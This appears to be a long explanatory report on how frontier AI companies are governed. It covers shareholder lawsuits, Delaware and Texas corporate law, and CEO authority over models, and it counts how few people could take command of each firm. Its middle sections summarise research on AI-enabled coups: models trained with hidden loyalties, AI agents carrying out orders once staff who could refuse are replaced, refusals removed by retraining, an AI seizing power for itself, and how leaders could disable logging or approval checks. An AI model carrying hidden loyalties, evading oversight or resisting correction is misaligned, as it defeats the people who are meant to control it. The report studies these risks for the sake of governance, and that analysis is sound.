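Tesla argued that investors had made an excellent bargain, because Musk's stake would grow by about six percentage points, and only if the company's value rose by $600 billion. McCormick replied that Musk already stood to gain over $10 billion from every $50 billion of growth and had no intention of leaving, yet the board never asked whether it needed to pay him more.

Tesla then asked its shareholders to approve the award again and to move the company's legal home to Texas. They agreed to both in June 2024, and this time the voting papers included McCormick's opinion. In December McCormick ruled that a vote held after the trial could not reverse its outcome.

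On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored the award. The justices disagreed about whether Musk and the directors had breached their duties and left that question open, agreeing only that cancellation was the wrong remedy. Musk had worked for about six years and met every target, and a court could not undo that work. The rise in value of his existing shares was not payment for it. Tornetta had dropped his request for a partial cancellation and never asked for rescissory damages, so the court awarded $1. It also reduced his lawyers' fee from $345 million to about $54.5 million, according to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*.

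The case is weak evidence that courts can restrain a dominant executive. A holder of nine shares did get a judge to take $55.8 billion away from the richest person in the world, but the order lasted less than two years. Still, the final ruling may help other insiders less than it seems to, because Musk won on the basis that he had given Tesla years of work in exchange for the options. The founder who borrowed chips at a quarter of their market rent gave the company nothing similar, and a careful plaintiff would ask for money as well as cancellation. Bell, Kristy and Grasso point out in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission* that the ruling left open many questions about who counts as a controlling shareholder.

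### Delaware's Senate Bill 21

By then Delaware's legislature had answered that question with Senate Bill 21, enacted on March 25, 2025, which rewrote the rules for deals with insiders. The law did not apply to the Tesla case, which was already in court.

| | Before | Since March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can count as a controller | A holder of most of the votes, or a smaller holder who controls the company or the deal in fact | A holder of most of the votes or the right to elect most directors, or a holder of at least a third of the votes with equivalent power |
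| What spares a controller's deal from fairness review | Approval by independent directors and also by the other shareholders | Either approval, except in deals that take a company private |
| Doubts about a listed company's independent directors | Facts that raise a reasonable doubt | "Substantial and particularized facts" |
| Records open to shareholders | Sometimes included emails | Mostly formal documents |

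With 21.9% of the votes, Musk would not have counted as Tesla's controller under these rules. Zuckerberg still counts as Meta's controller, but his deals with the company are easier to protect. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) explains that a court cannot award damages over a deal or order it stopped if the deal properly received one of the approvals, a protection lawyers call a safe harbour.

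Two disinterested directors could therefore protect the cheap loan of chips from this kind of lawsuit. They would need to know all the important facts, have the authority to refuse, and approve the loan in good faith and without gross negligence. A court would not consider them dependent on the founder merely because the founder's votes put them on the board. A secret loan would not get this protection, so the law still gives the founder a good reason to disclose it.

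Supporters of the statute wanted to keep companies in Delaware, which earns a lot from their fees. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the statute for the state, cites concern that companies would move elsewhere. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) also stresses predictability. In a 2024 case about the dating company Match Group, Delaware's Supreme Court had confirmed that even routine deals with a controller needed both approvals to escape fairness review. Many such deals are good for everyone, and a company that has to fight a lawsuit over each one will make fewer of them.

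Critics objected that the legislature was taking away the Court of Chancery's power to do justice in individual cases. Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in the energy company Clearway, challenged the law on this ground and because it applied to some past deals. On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments, holding that the safe harbours do not unconstitutionally strip the Court of Chancery of its jurisdiction (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*). The court decided whether the legislature could pass the law, not whether one committee, on a board the controller elected, is enough protection.

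### The Texas ownership threshold

Texas went further in restricting who can sue. Under Senate Bill 29, which took effect on May 14, 2025, a listed Texas company can require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before they bring a derivative suit. Tesla adopted the 3% maximum within days, and SpaceX later did the same. A stake that size in either company costs tens of billions of dollars, so an investor with nine shares could not bring Tornetta's case there today.

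Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* also codified a version of the business judgment rule and limited shareholders' access to records. Shareholders can't use a records request to gather evidence against the company if they are in a lawsuit with it or the company expects them to be. They can still obtain documents through the lawsuit itself, but they often need the evidence earlier to show that they have a case.

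In the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the sponsor blames recent shifts in Delaware law for raising companies' costs and risks. Dykema's *Corporate Law Overhaul* (2025) describes the threshold as a way to curb lawsuits by people with small stakes. The concern is fair because a lawyer can recruit someone with a few shares, sue over a harmless decision and collect a fee when the company settles to avoid legal expenses. *Derivative Suits* (2026) reported in March that a district court had upheld the threshold against a shareholder's challenge.

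Even so, the few funds that own 3% of such a large company often have other business with it or prefer to sell their shares quietly. None of Tesla's largest investors brought the case that Tornetta did.

### Who can enforce a public benefit

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance profit against the public benefit and the interests of the people they affect. (On safety and security, OpenAI Group's charter goes further, and two attorneys general can enforce the promises behind it.)

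This duty is easy to satisfy. A director meets it by making an informed and disinterested decision that is not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Suppose Anthropic's directors read a staff report that a new model could help criminals attack hospitals, discuss it for a day and release the model anyway because competitors are close behind. A court would probably uphold their decision. Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over how to balance the interests involved, so a founder with $20 billion of Anthropic shares can also vote to release the model.

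Only shareholders can sue over the balance, alone or as a group. At a private company such as OpenAI Group, they must own at least 2% of the shares, a stake worth about $10 billion when the company recapitalized in October 2025. At a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

Anthropic's listing in November therefore created many more potential plaintiffs. The minimum holding needed to sue fell from nearly $30 billion of stock to about $2 million, or 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. A few employees worried about safety could pool enough shares to sue, if they also met the other rules for derivative suits. They would still have to overcome courts' deference to directors.

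Members of the public can't sue to enforce the balance. Under the statute, only shareholders who meet the minimum can bring such cases, and directors owe no duty to anyone merely for having an interest in the public benefit or being affected by the company's conduct. Someone harmed by a model might still have a claim under another law.

There is a practical argument against letting beneficiaries sue. Anthropic's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, so giving every beneficiary that right would create eight billion possible plaintiffs with conflicting demands. One might want a model delayed, while another might need it for medical research. But without that right, the people the purpose is meant to protect depend on shareholders to enforce it, and shareholders often make money when directors neglect it.

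The public has no general right to know how the company is doing. A public benefit corporation must report on its purpose at least every two years, but only to its shareholders unless its charter or bylaws require more.

### Seven years of litigation at Meta

The case against Meta's directors began on April 25, 2018, according to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures*. It followed the revelation that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. In 2019 Meta agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over its privacy practices. Shareholders sought at least $7 billion, claiming that the directors had failed to stop repeated violations and then overpaid the agency to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability.

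The first accusation was a failure of oversight. Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith attempt to monitor serious legal risks, or if they knowingly ignore warnings. Such claims rarely get far because a shareholder must prove bad faith, not just poor supervision. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) describes the Meta case as the first such claim to reach trial since a 1996 ruling set out the modern rule.

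The trial opened on July 16, 2025, and the parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to give evidence. The settlement was for $190 million, according to November court papers reported by Claims Journal (2025). The court approved it in April 2026, almost eight years after the first complaint. Insurance, rather than the directors, paid the settlement. Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement* reports that Meta also agreed to strengthen its privacy oversight and its protections for whistleblowers.

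The settlement was one of the largest recoveries ever in a Delaware derivative suit, but it was less than Meta plans to invest in an average day of 2026. It didn't reduce Zuckerberg's votes or remove him from any post. The defendants settled just before they would have had to testify under oath, which may have worried them more than the money. If so, the main effect of such cases may come from what a trial would make public, though a settlement keeps most of that private.

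### The White House accord

Lawsuits like these start when someone discovers the misconduct, so regular checks inside a company might do more than a larger fine. Listed US companies already have to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and outside auditors must examine the controls at larger companies. In 2026 the federal government asked AI developers to voluntarily do something similar for their models.

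On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

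The accord came without dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported in December that the companies had agreed on some:

- By December 31, 2026, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee.

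The auditors have no binding deadline. The accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding, and a company that misses a deadline faces no set penalty. Each company also chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is reasonable, because an auditor who depends on a company for repeat business may hesitate to criticise it.

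The controls mainly cover dangerous models, such as ones that could help make weapons or that break into computer systems. As Mascellino describes them, they don't address a chief executive who uses a safe model for a private purpose. An internal team that tracks every large training run might still come across such a case, and its reports to the board committee would probably be formal papers that shareholders can demand to see. If directors ignored a written warning, a later claim of failed oversight would be much stronger. At SpaceX, however, Musk can dismiss any director on the committee, and few shareholders could sue.

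### When the company makes money

In a different version of the story about the 20,000 chips, the founder has no private venture. The company keeps the chips and uses them to build a system that helps a friendly foreign government identify and track its critics. The government pays $5 billion, and the contract is legal in both countries.

The duty of loyalty now offers much less protection. The founder is no longer on both sides of the deal, so a court would normally apply the business judgment rule and defer to the board. A shareholder would have trouble showing any loss, because the company earned $5 billion. If the government had also promised the founder a personal favour, a shareholder might be able to argue a conflict of interest, but would need evidence of the promise.

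Delaware law sets one limit that doesn't depend on profit. Directors and officers breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly make the company break the law, even if doing so is profitable. If the founder had won the contract with a bribe, shareholders could sue over it. But powerful AI may allow harmful uses that no legislature has yet thought to ban, and company law does little to restrict those uses while they remain legal.

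At a public benefit corporation, the directors would also have to weigh the interests of the people under surveillance, but they could do that in an informed discussion and still sign the contract. The government's critics could not challenge the decision in court on the grounds that the company is meant to benefit them. Some shareholders could sue, but if they blocked the contract, they would lose their part of the $5 billion.

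## What a chief executive can order without a shareholder vote

A chief executive can direct most of a frontier AI company's money, staff and computers without asking shareholders, and often without asking the board. Courts defer to directors who have discussed a harmful but legal contract, though many such decisions never reach the board. Staff can still refuse to carry out an order, but that check weakens as AI takes over more of their work.

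### What boards delegate

No Delaware statute lists what a chief executive may decide. The law leaves this to the bylaws and the board, and large companies usually have a policy that lets managers at each level approve contracts up to a set amount. A typical division looks like this:

| Matter | What the chief executive can usually do | What normally returns to the board |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Spend within the yearly budget and move funds between projects | The budget itself, large loans, contracts above the set amount |
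| Staff | Hire, dismiss and reorganise | Appointing and paying the most senior officers |
| Computing power | Assign chips to training, research or customers | New data centres and supply contracts above the set amount |
| Unreleased models | Decide who may use them, and for what | Little, unless a safety policy requires it |
| Releases | Decide when to release a model, and to whom | Little, unless the directors have reserved the decision |
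| Ownership | Negotiate and propose | New shares, mergers, charter amendments, sales of substantially all the assets |

Shareholders normally vote only on some of the ownership matters, and on who the directors are.

Dollar limits work better for purchases than for computing power. Suppose the board of Halyard, the invented company with five directors, must approve any contract above $50 million. The chief executive moves 10,000 chips that Halyard already owns to a private project for six months. At $2 per chip-hour, customers would have paid about $88 million to rent them, but the limit doesn't apply because the transfer involves no contract. A limit set in chip-hours would cover it.

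People inside a company can also do things with a model that customers can't. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), customers get metered and logged access with limited permissions, while internal users may be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions, adjust the guidelines for its behaviour and connect it to other tools. When a public product goes wrong, customers and journalists complain and the company often fixes it, but they rarely see how the company uses its models internally.

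### Who signs off on a dangerous model

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for models that could cause catastrophes, and both leave the ordinary decision with the chief executive.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which the framework states cannot "filibuster". Changes to the framework go through the same process. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports.

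Anthropic gives its board a somewhat larger role. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, the chief executive and a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and the trust can ask for an outside review of any risk report.

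The board and the trust must both approve the report when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger its competitors already create. This exception is valuable because a company in a race is likely to make that argument. But it applies only if the argument plays "a major role", and the people who write the report have a lot of influence over which arguments look major.

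In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This earlier checkpoint would bring unreleased models under review. How much it would restrain a chief executive depends on who has to accept the documents.

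All these rules cover catastrophes such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks or AI that escapes control. They might not require a chief executive to get anyone's approval before using a reasonably safe model for a private political project.

### Orders take hours, and boards meet every few months

OpenAI showed in August 2026 how fast management can act. On the night of August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's highest level of concern for hacking ability. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By August 18 it had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*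 (2026). In November, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that OpenAI had a system to stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order.

These were cautious orders, and a company would be less safe if it had to wait for its directors before pausing a dangerous model. But a chief executive can use the same authority to start something just as quickly.

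If a board meets every three months, a problem that arises on a random day comes about six and a half weeks, on average, before the next regular meeting. Directors can meet the same day in an emergency, but only if somebody tells them about it. Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates on reports that staff may have broken the safety policy. It hears sooner if the company has investigated a report, found it true and judged the safety risk material, so the company's own staff mostly decide which reports reach the board early.

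OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board in advance, according to Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). She also said, according to PYMNTS, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes and had not disclosed his involvement with its startup fund.

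Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, replied that the company was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He also cited the WilmerHale review's finding that concerns about product safety and security did not lead to the dismissal. In his reply, he did not dispute what Toner said about ChatGPT.

The failure to alert the board may have been innocent, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT quietly and its chief executive may not have expected much from it. But directors then hear only about what management guesses will matter, and in this case the guess was badly wrong.

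### When AI replaces the people who could refuse

Directors can't object to an order they don't know about, but the staff who carry it out usually know something and can object. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders have always been limited by their need for other people to carry out their orders. A general who wants to seize a government needs soldiers to follow him, and officials to keep the state running afterwards. Each of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. If AI can do their work, a leader no longer needs their consent. The paper is mainly about the seizure of a country, but it counts the leader of an AI company among the possible threats. It identifies three risk factors.

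A chief executive could have the company's AI agents openly put his or her orders above everyone else's. At a company like SpaceX or Meta, where the chief executive has voting control, directors who objected would soon lose their seats. A chief executive without voting control could lose the job, but dismissal works partly because staff stop taking orders from a person who no longer has authority. AI agents might continue the work until somebody changed their instructions or cut off the former chief executive's access, so the board would also need quick help from technical staff.

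Another is hidden loyalty, where somebody trains a model to look neutral while it secretly serves one person. If the model then helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. A controlling shareholder has less need to deceive the board, though a hidden loyalty could still help in deceiving a government that bought the model. It would be more useful to a hired chief executive without controlling votes, because it could help them keep command after the directors object. A few engineers with access to the training process might create a hidden loyalty without shareholder votes or the chief executive's involvement.

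The last is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A small group that alone had the best AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design could outmatch everyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes an executive and a few trusted researchers getting unrestricted use of their company's next model. Chief executives ordinarily decide who may use an unreleased model, so they start with this power whether or not they have voting control. Voting control affects how long they can keep it. If a few weeks of exclusive use were enough to outmatch everyone else, a hired chief executive would be nearly as dangerous as a controlling founder.

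#### How many people could still object

The more people a private project needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse to take part or warn a director. Suppose a project needs 40 people who understand its purpose, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or warning a director. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If AI does the work of 35 of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Real people influence each other, so these figures are only an illustration. A leader who needs only five people can also pick the five least likely to object, which would lower the chance further.

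Frontier companies have not reached that point. They still need engineers to fix failed training runs, operators to keep data centres working, and outside suppliers. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate even entry-level AI research, but said such automation was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Models have improved since then.

AI already does much of the leading labs' coding, so fewer people read the code closely enough to see what it is for. Some people can still object, because people decide which projects get chips and who may use a new model. But many of them may help without knowing what they are helping with, like the Halyard engineers who moved jobs because the order looked normal.

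Large projects also leave traces, such as entries in the chip schedule, network logs and missing revenue, which is a good reason to doubt that a chief executive could hide one that used half the company's computers. But these traces expose a project only if somebody checks them. OpenAI was slow to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, even though nobody in charge was trying to hide anything.

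#### Replies to the paper

One participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a leader who used AI to seize power would also make it much easier for the AI to seize power for itself. The leader would have to trust the AI with the crucial steps and would have few people left to keep it under control. If leaders believe this, even selfish ones have a reason to hesitate.

In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar stressed that gradual changes, as well as deliberate grabs, could concentrate power to an extreme degree. Inside a company, AI might take over one team's work each quarter because it is cheaper. The board would have no reason to object to any single step, but after a few years the chief executive might need very few people, without anyone having planned it.

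### Internal checks and who could switch them off

Most proposed checks on a company's leaders are rules the company would impose on itself, and its leaders may be able to remove them.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that could replace all of the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Beyond that threshold, it recommends that developers restrict what every insider can do, "up to and including the company's CEO". But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. In May 2025 Anthropic had loosened a related rule by removing sophisticated insiders from the list of threats that its security standard at the time had to withstand.

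#### Approval by several people

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists approval by several people as one of the protections for the weights of unreleased models. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.) In 2024, Anthropic announced plans for a similar rule.

A rule requiring several people to approve any copying of a model's weights can stop a lone engineer from taking the model. It does less against a chief executive, who can usually change the rule or dismiss the approvers. It would be stronger if one approver answered to the board and only the board could replace them, but at SpaceX, Musk could get around even this by replacing the directors. The rule also covers only copying, so a private project could still run the model where it is already stored.

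#### Records that leaders cannot erase

Anthropic wants to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by both people and models. It calls this state "eyes on everything" and describes it as a public goal, not a firm commitment.

The managers who run a monitoring system can narrow it or turn it off, and they will sometimes have a business reason to, such as the computing overhead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put that overhead at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. The logs would be much harder to erase if an outside body kept its own copy, because the chief executive would need that body's help. The company could still stop sending new entries, but the gap would be a warning.

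Someone also has to read the records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out what internal auditors might see, from organisation charts and policies to staff interviews, system logs and code. Auditors who saw only the policies would probably miss a private project running on the company's chips. The same is true of the outside auditors that companies are to hire under the White House accord.

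Management can also weaken a check by reorganising the people who perform it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, management can normally move such a team without a shareholder vote.

#### Wider access to the strongest models

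If directors, safety staff and outside researchers can use the same models as the chief executive, no small group has a large advantage. Directors could also have a model read thousands of pages of logs that they would never finish reading themselves.

The chief executive can remove this check by withholding a model, and may have a good reason to. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that, because of this ability, a coup in which a small group hacks a country's autonomous weapons looks much closer. Releasing such a model to everyone would give criminals its hacking ability, while keeping it inside the company would give a few people a dangerous advantage. Giving access to the board's own experts and several independent institutions is a reasonable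 compromise. Access under a contract, like Microsoft's at OpenAI, is harder to withdraw because the other side can sue.

#### Protection for whistleblowers

Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can notice if the company's public account is misleading. At least one board member must receive any staff report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The main policy has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive, though Anthropic has a separate, more detailed reporting policy.

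California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and to pass the reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to give that person the report. A company may not punish these employees for reporting dangers to the state's attorney general or federal authorities.

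A chief executive can't suspend a state law, though the state legislature could repeal it and Congress could override it. The law's main limit is its scope. Its special protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who schedules chips would probably have to rely on older, more general laws. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the law defines as a risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Secretly helping a politician would not obviously qualify unless the company also broke the law's other rules.

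#### Models that refuse

Whistleblower laws become less useful as AI replaces the employees they protect. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want the AI itself to refuse to help anyone seize power. Anthropic has adopted a version of this idea in its published constitution for its Claude models. It wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks.

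If this worked, AI workers would restore some of the resistance that human staff provide, and perhaps more, since a model has no salary to lose. But people with access to the weights can remove a model's refusals with modest further training. Companies also make versions that refuse almost nothing, to test what a model could do if misused. A chief executive who can get access to such a version can use it for tasks the public version would refuse.

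One reply to the paper's announcement suggested that instead of keeping a permanent version without refusals, companies could remove the refusals for a particular test and delete that copy afterwards. Several people could then approve each removal, and the company could log it. Anthropic also plans to have AI search its development logs for training that conflicts with its published constitution, which might expose an attempt to remove the refusals quietly.

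One objection to building models that can refuse their developer is that the developer needs to be able to correct a model that has gone wrong. A model that misjudges what is illegitimate might resist a lawful order, such as a new board's instruction to cut off a dismissed chief executive. Letting a model decline to take part, but not sabotage the work or resist retraining, avoids most of this danger. However, it also lets anyone who controls the training eventually get a model that agrees to take part.

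## The smallest group that can take command at each firm

Most internal checks on a chief executive last only as long as the board supports them. Among the five frontier companies, the smallest group that could replace most of the board ranges from one person at Meta and SpaceX to six at OpenAI. Voting theory, which studies how votes turn into decisions, has two measures that help compare such groups.

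### Winning coalitions and decisive votes

A winning coalition is a group with enough votes to pass a decision even if everyone else opposes it. It is a minimal winning coalition if it would fail after losing any one member. On a board of seven directors with one vote each, any four form a minimal winning coalition. Any five also win, but their coalition isn't minimal because it could lose a member and still win.

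When votes are unequal, minimal winning coalitions can differ in size. Suppose one shareholder has 40% of the votes and 60 others have 1% each. The large holder needs 11 of the others for a majority, which makes a coalition of 12. Without the large holder, a majority takes 51 of the others. The smallest coalition matters most to someone who wants to take command, because every extra person might refuse or warn somebody.

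The Banzhaf index measures how often one voter's support changes the outcome. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, published it in 1965 to show that weighted voting can mislead. On the governing board of Nassau County, New York, six representatives had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58. Any two of the three largest could pass a motion. If only one of them supported it, the three smallest could add at most 25 votes, which was too few to pass it. The representative with 21 votes could therefore never change the outcome.

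The index for one voter starts with the number of combinations of other voters that would lose without this voter's support but win with it. Dividing that number by the total for all voters gives the index.

#### An example with three shareholders

Suppose three shareholders have 26%, 25% and 49% of the votes, and a decision needs more than half. The holder with 26% faces four possible situations:

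| Others in favour | Votes without the 26% holder | Votes with the 26% holder | Does the 26% change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 26% | No, it fails anyway |
| The 25% holder | 25% | 51% | Yes |
| The 49% holder | 49% | 75% | Yes |
| Both | 74% | 100% | No, it passes anyway |

The 26% holder is decisive twice, and so are the other two holders. The total is therefore six, and each holder has an index of 2/6, or one third. Any two of them can win together, so the holder with 49% has no more power than the holder with 25%.

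These percentages are close to those at Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin have 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes. But the remaining votes are spread among many investors who don't vote as a bloc. If tens of thousands of small holders had the 49% in the example and each voted by coin toss, about 24.5 points would go to each side. The two founders would then win whenever they agreed, and if they disagreed, the one with 26% would win with about 50.5%.

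The larger founder's vote then settles almost every decision, so the larger founder's index is close to one and everyone else's, including the smaller founder's, is close to zero. The founders' combined index has risen from two thirds to nearly one, although neither has gained a vote.

Brin's near-zero power index depends on the assumption that other shareholders vote as if by coin toss. Real investors often vote the same way, as they do on equal voting rights, and their support could let Brin defeat Page. But no other shareholder has nearly as many votes as either founder. Page and Brin can settle a matter in one conversation, while bringing the other shareholders to one founder's side requires persuading thousands of them in public.

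A shareholder with 61% of the votes, roughly Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta, wins any majority vote even if all the other shareholders unite in opposition. That shareholder's voting power index is therefore exactly one, and everyone else's is zero.

#### What a tie-breaking vote is worth

The index also applies to boards. Under the charter that loops described in October 2026, before Anthropic's listing, the company had six directors and an empty seat, and the chief executive could usually break ties. Without the tie-breaking rule, each director would be decisive in 10 of the 32 combinations of the other five directors' votes, or 31%.

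A tie-break works like a second vote. It made Dario Amodei decisive in 20 of the 32 combinations and each of the others decisive in eight. His index was therefore one third, twice what it would have been with an ordinary vote.

### Counting the people

The table below counts people, not shares. Where an institution holds the votes, the table counts the people who decide how the institution acts. It assumes that every seat is filled, everyone attends and everyone outside the group is opposed. A sale of the main assets means a sale of substantially all the company's assets, which by default needs approval from both the board and the shareholders.

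| Company | Replace most of the board | Dismiss the chief executive | Block a charter change | Approve a sale of the main assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | **1:** Zuckerberg has over half the votes | **More than half the directors**, though Zuckerberg could replace them and return | **1:** a change cannot pass without Zuckerberg's votes | **1:** Zuckerberg, once he has chosen a willing board |
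| Alphabet | **2:** Page and Brin have over half the votes together | **More than half the directors**, or **2** if the founders first replace the board | **2:** a change needs over half of all votes | **2:** Page and Brin, once they have chosen a willing board |
| SpaceX | **1:** Musk has enough votes to decide both board elections | **1:** only Class B holders can remove Musk, and he controls that vote | **1:** a change cannot pass without Musk's votes | **1:** Musk, once he has chosen a willing board |
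| OpenAI | **6** of the Foundation's 11 directors, who appoint the company's board | **5** of the company's 9 directors | **5** of the company's 9 directors, who can refuse to propose it | **6** people with majorities on both boards, plus a shareholder vote |
| Anthropic | **3** of the trust's 5 trustees, who elect 4 of 7 directors | **4** of 7 directors | **4** founders or **4** directors; **3** trustees if it would harm the trust's stock | **6:** 4 directors and 4 founders, with 2 people counted in both groups |
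| Microsoft | **Probably dozens** of institutions, because no holder dominates | **More than half the directors** | **About half the directors**, who can refuse to propose it | **More than half the directors**, plus probably dozens of institutions |

Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft have had boards of roughly ten to fifteen people in recent years, so a majority is about six to eight people. The OpenAI figures assume that Paul Christiano sits only on the Foundation's board and that nobody has left either board. The Anthropic figures assume that the trustees decide by majority and that the charter adds nothing to Delaware's default rules on a sale.

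The smallest group that could approve a sale of Anthropic is six people. Four of the seven directors have to approve, and four of the seven founders have to direct the founders' share. Dario and Daniela Amodei are both directors and founders, so they would need only two other directors and two other founders. The trust would have elected at least one of those directors. The trustees could therefore stop the sale by replacing that director, but only if they heard about it before the company was committed.

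#### Microsoft's scattered owners

Microsoft, by contrast, has one class of stock and no dominant shareholder. Its largest shareholders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, each with less than a tenth of the votes in recent years. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, owns far less than 1% of the stock, so his job depends on the board.

Scattered ownership also makes it hard for shareholders to stop a board that is acting badly. If most of Microsoft's directors supported a bad order, shareholders would need weeks or months to organise enough votes against them. At Alphabet, Page and Brin could act against such a board much sooner. A dominant shareholder can be a valuable check on a hired chief executive, but that check is missing when the dominant shareholder is also the chief executive.

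Fewer new technology companies now start out with a single class of stock, as Microsoft has. Lichtenberg, using Jay Ritter's data, reported that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class. Across all industries, 41% did, compared with about 10% over the previous roughly 45 years.

### One person, two founders or a small committee

A low number is reassuring when it counts the people needed to dismiss a chief executive, because they can stop a bad order quickly, but worrying when it counts those needed to replace the board or sell the models, because an insider has fewer people to win over. It also matters who those people are. The low number for dismissal isn't reassuring at SpaceX, because the one person needed is the chief executive.

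Musk and Zuckerberg can each take command of their companies alone, partly because each already runs his company day to day. Taking command of Alphabet requires its two founders and a chief executive who will carry out their orders, though one of the founders could take that job.

Taking command requires more people at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the groups are still small. Three trustees could replace most of Anthropic's board, and six people could replace most of OpenAI's. An insider who wanted their help would have to persuade several people, any of whom could alert the public or a regulator.

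At OpenAI, five of the company's nine directors could dismiss Sam Altman, but they might not be able to keep him out. All nine also sit on the Foundation's board of eleven. If exactly five voted to dismiss him, the other six Foundation directors, including Altman, would be a majority there and could replace the five and bring him back. To make the dismissal last, the five would need the support of at least one more Foundation director, such as Zico Kolter or Christiano.

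#### Small groups that choose their successors

OpenAI's Foundation directors and Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so a gradual change in membership could have the same effect as a takeover. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so three who agreed could presumably decline to renew the other two and have a united trust within a year. Outsiders might see this as routine turnover.

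Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reported that the company's filing also lets the seven founders name ranked successors and keep the names confidential. There are good reasons for privacy, since a published ranking could cause resentment among colleagues or put pressure on the people named. But confidentiality makes it harder for investors and the public to know who might later help direct half of the general vote.

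#### Groups that change over time

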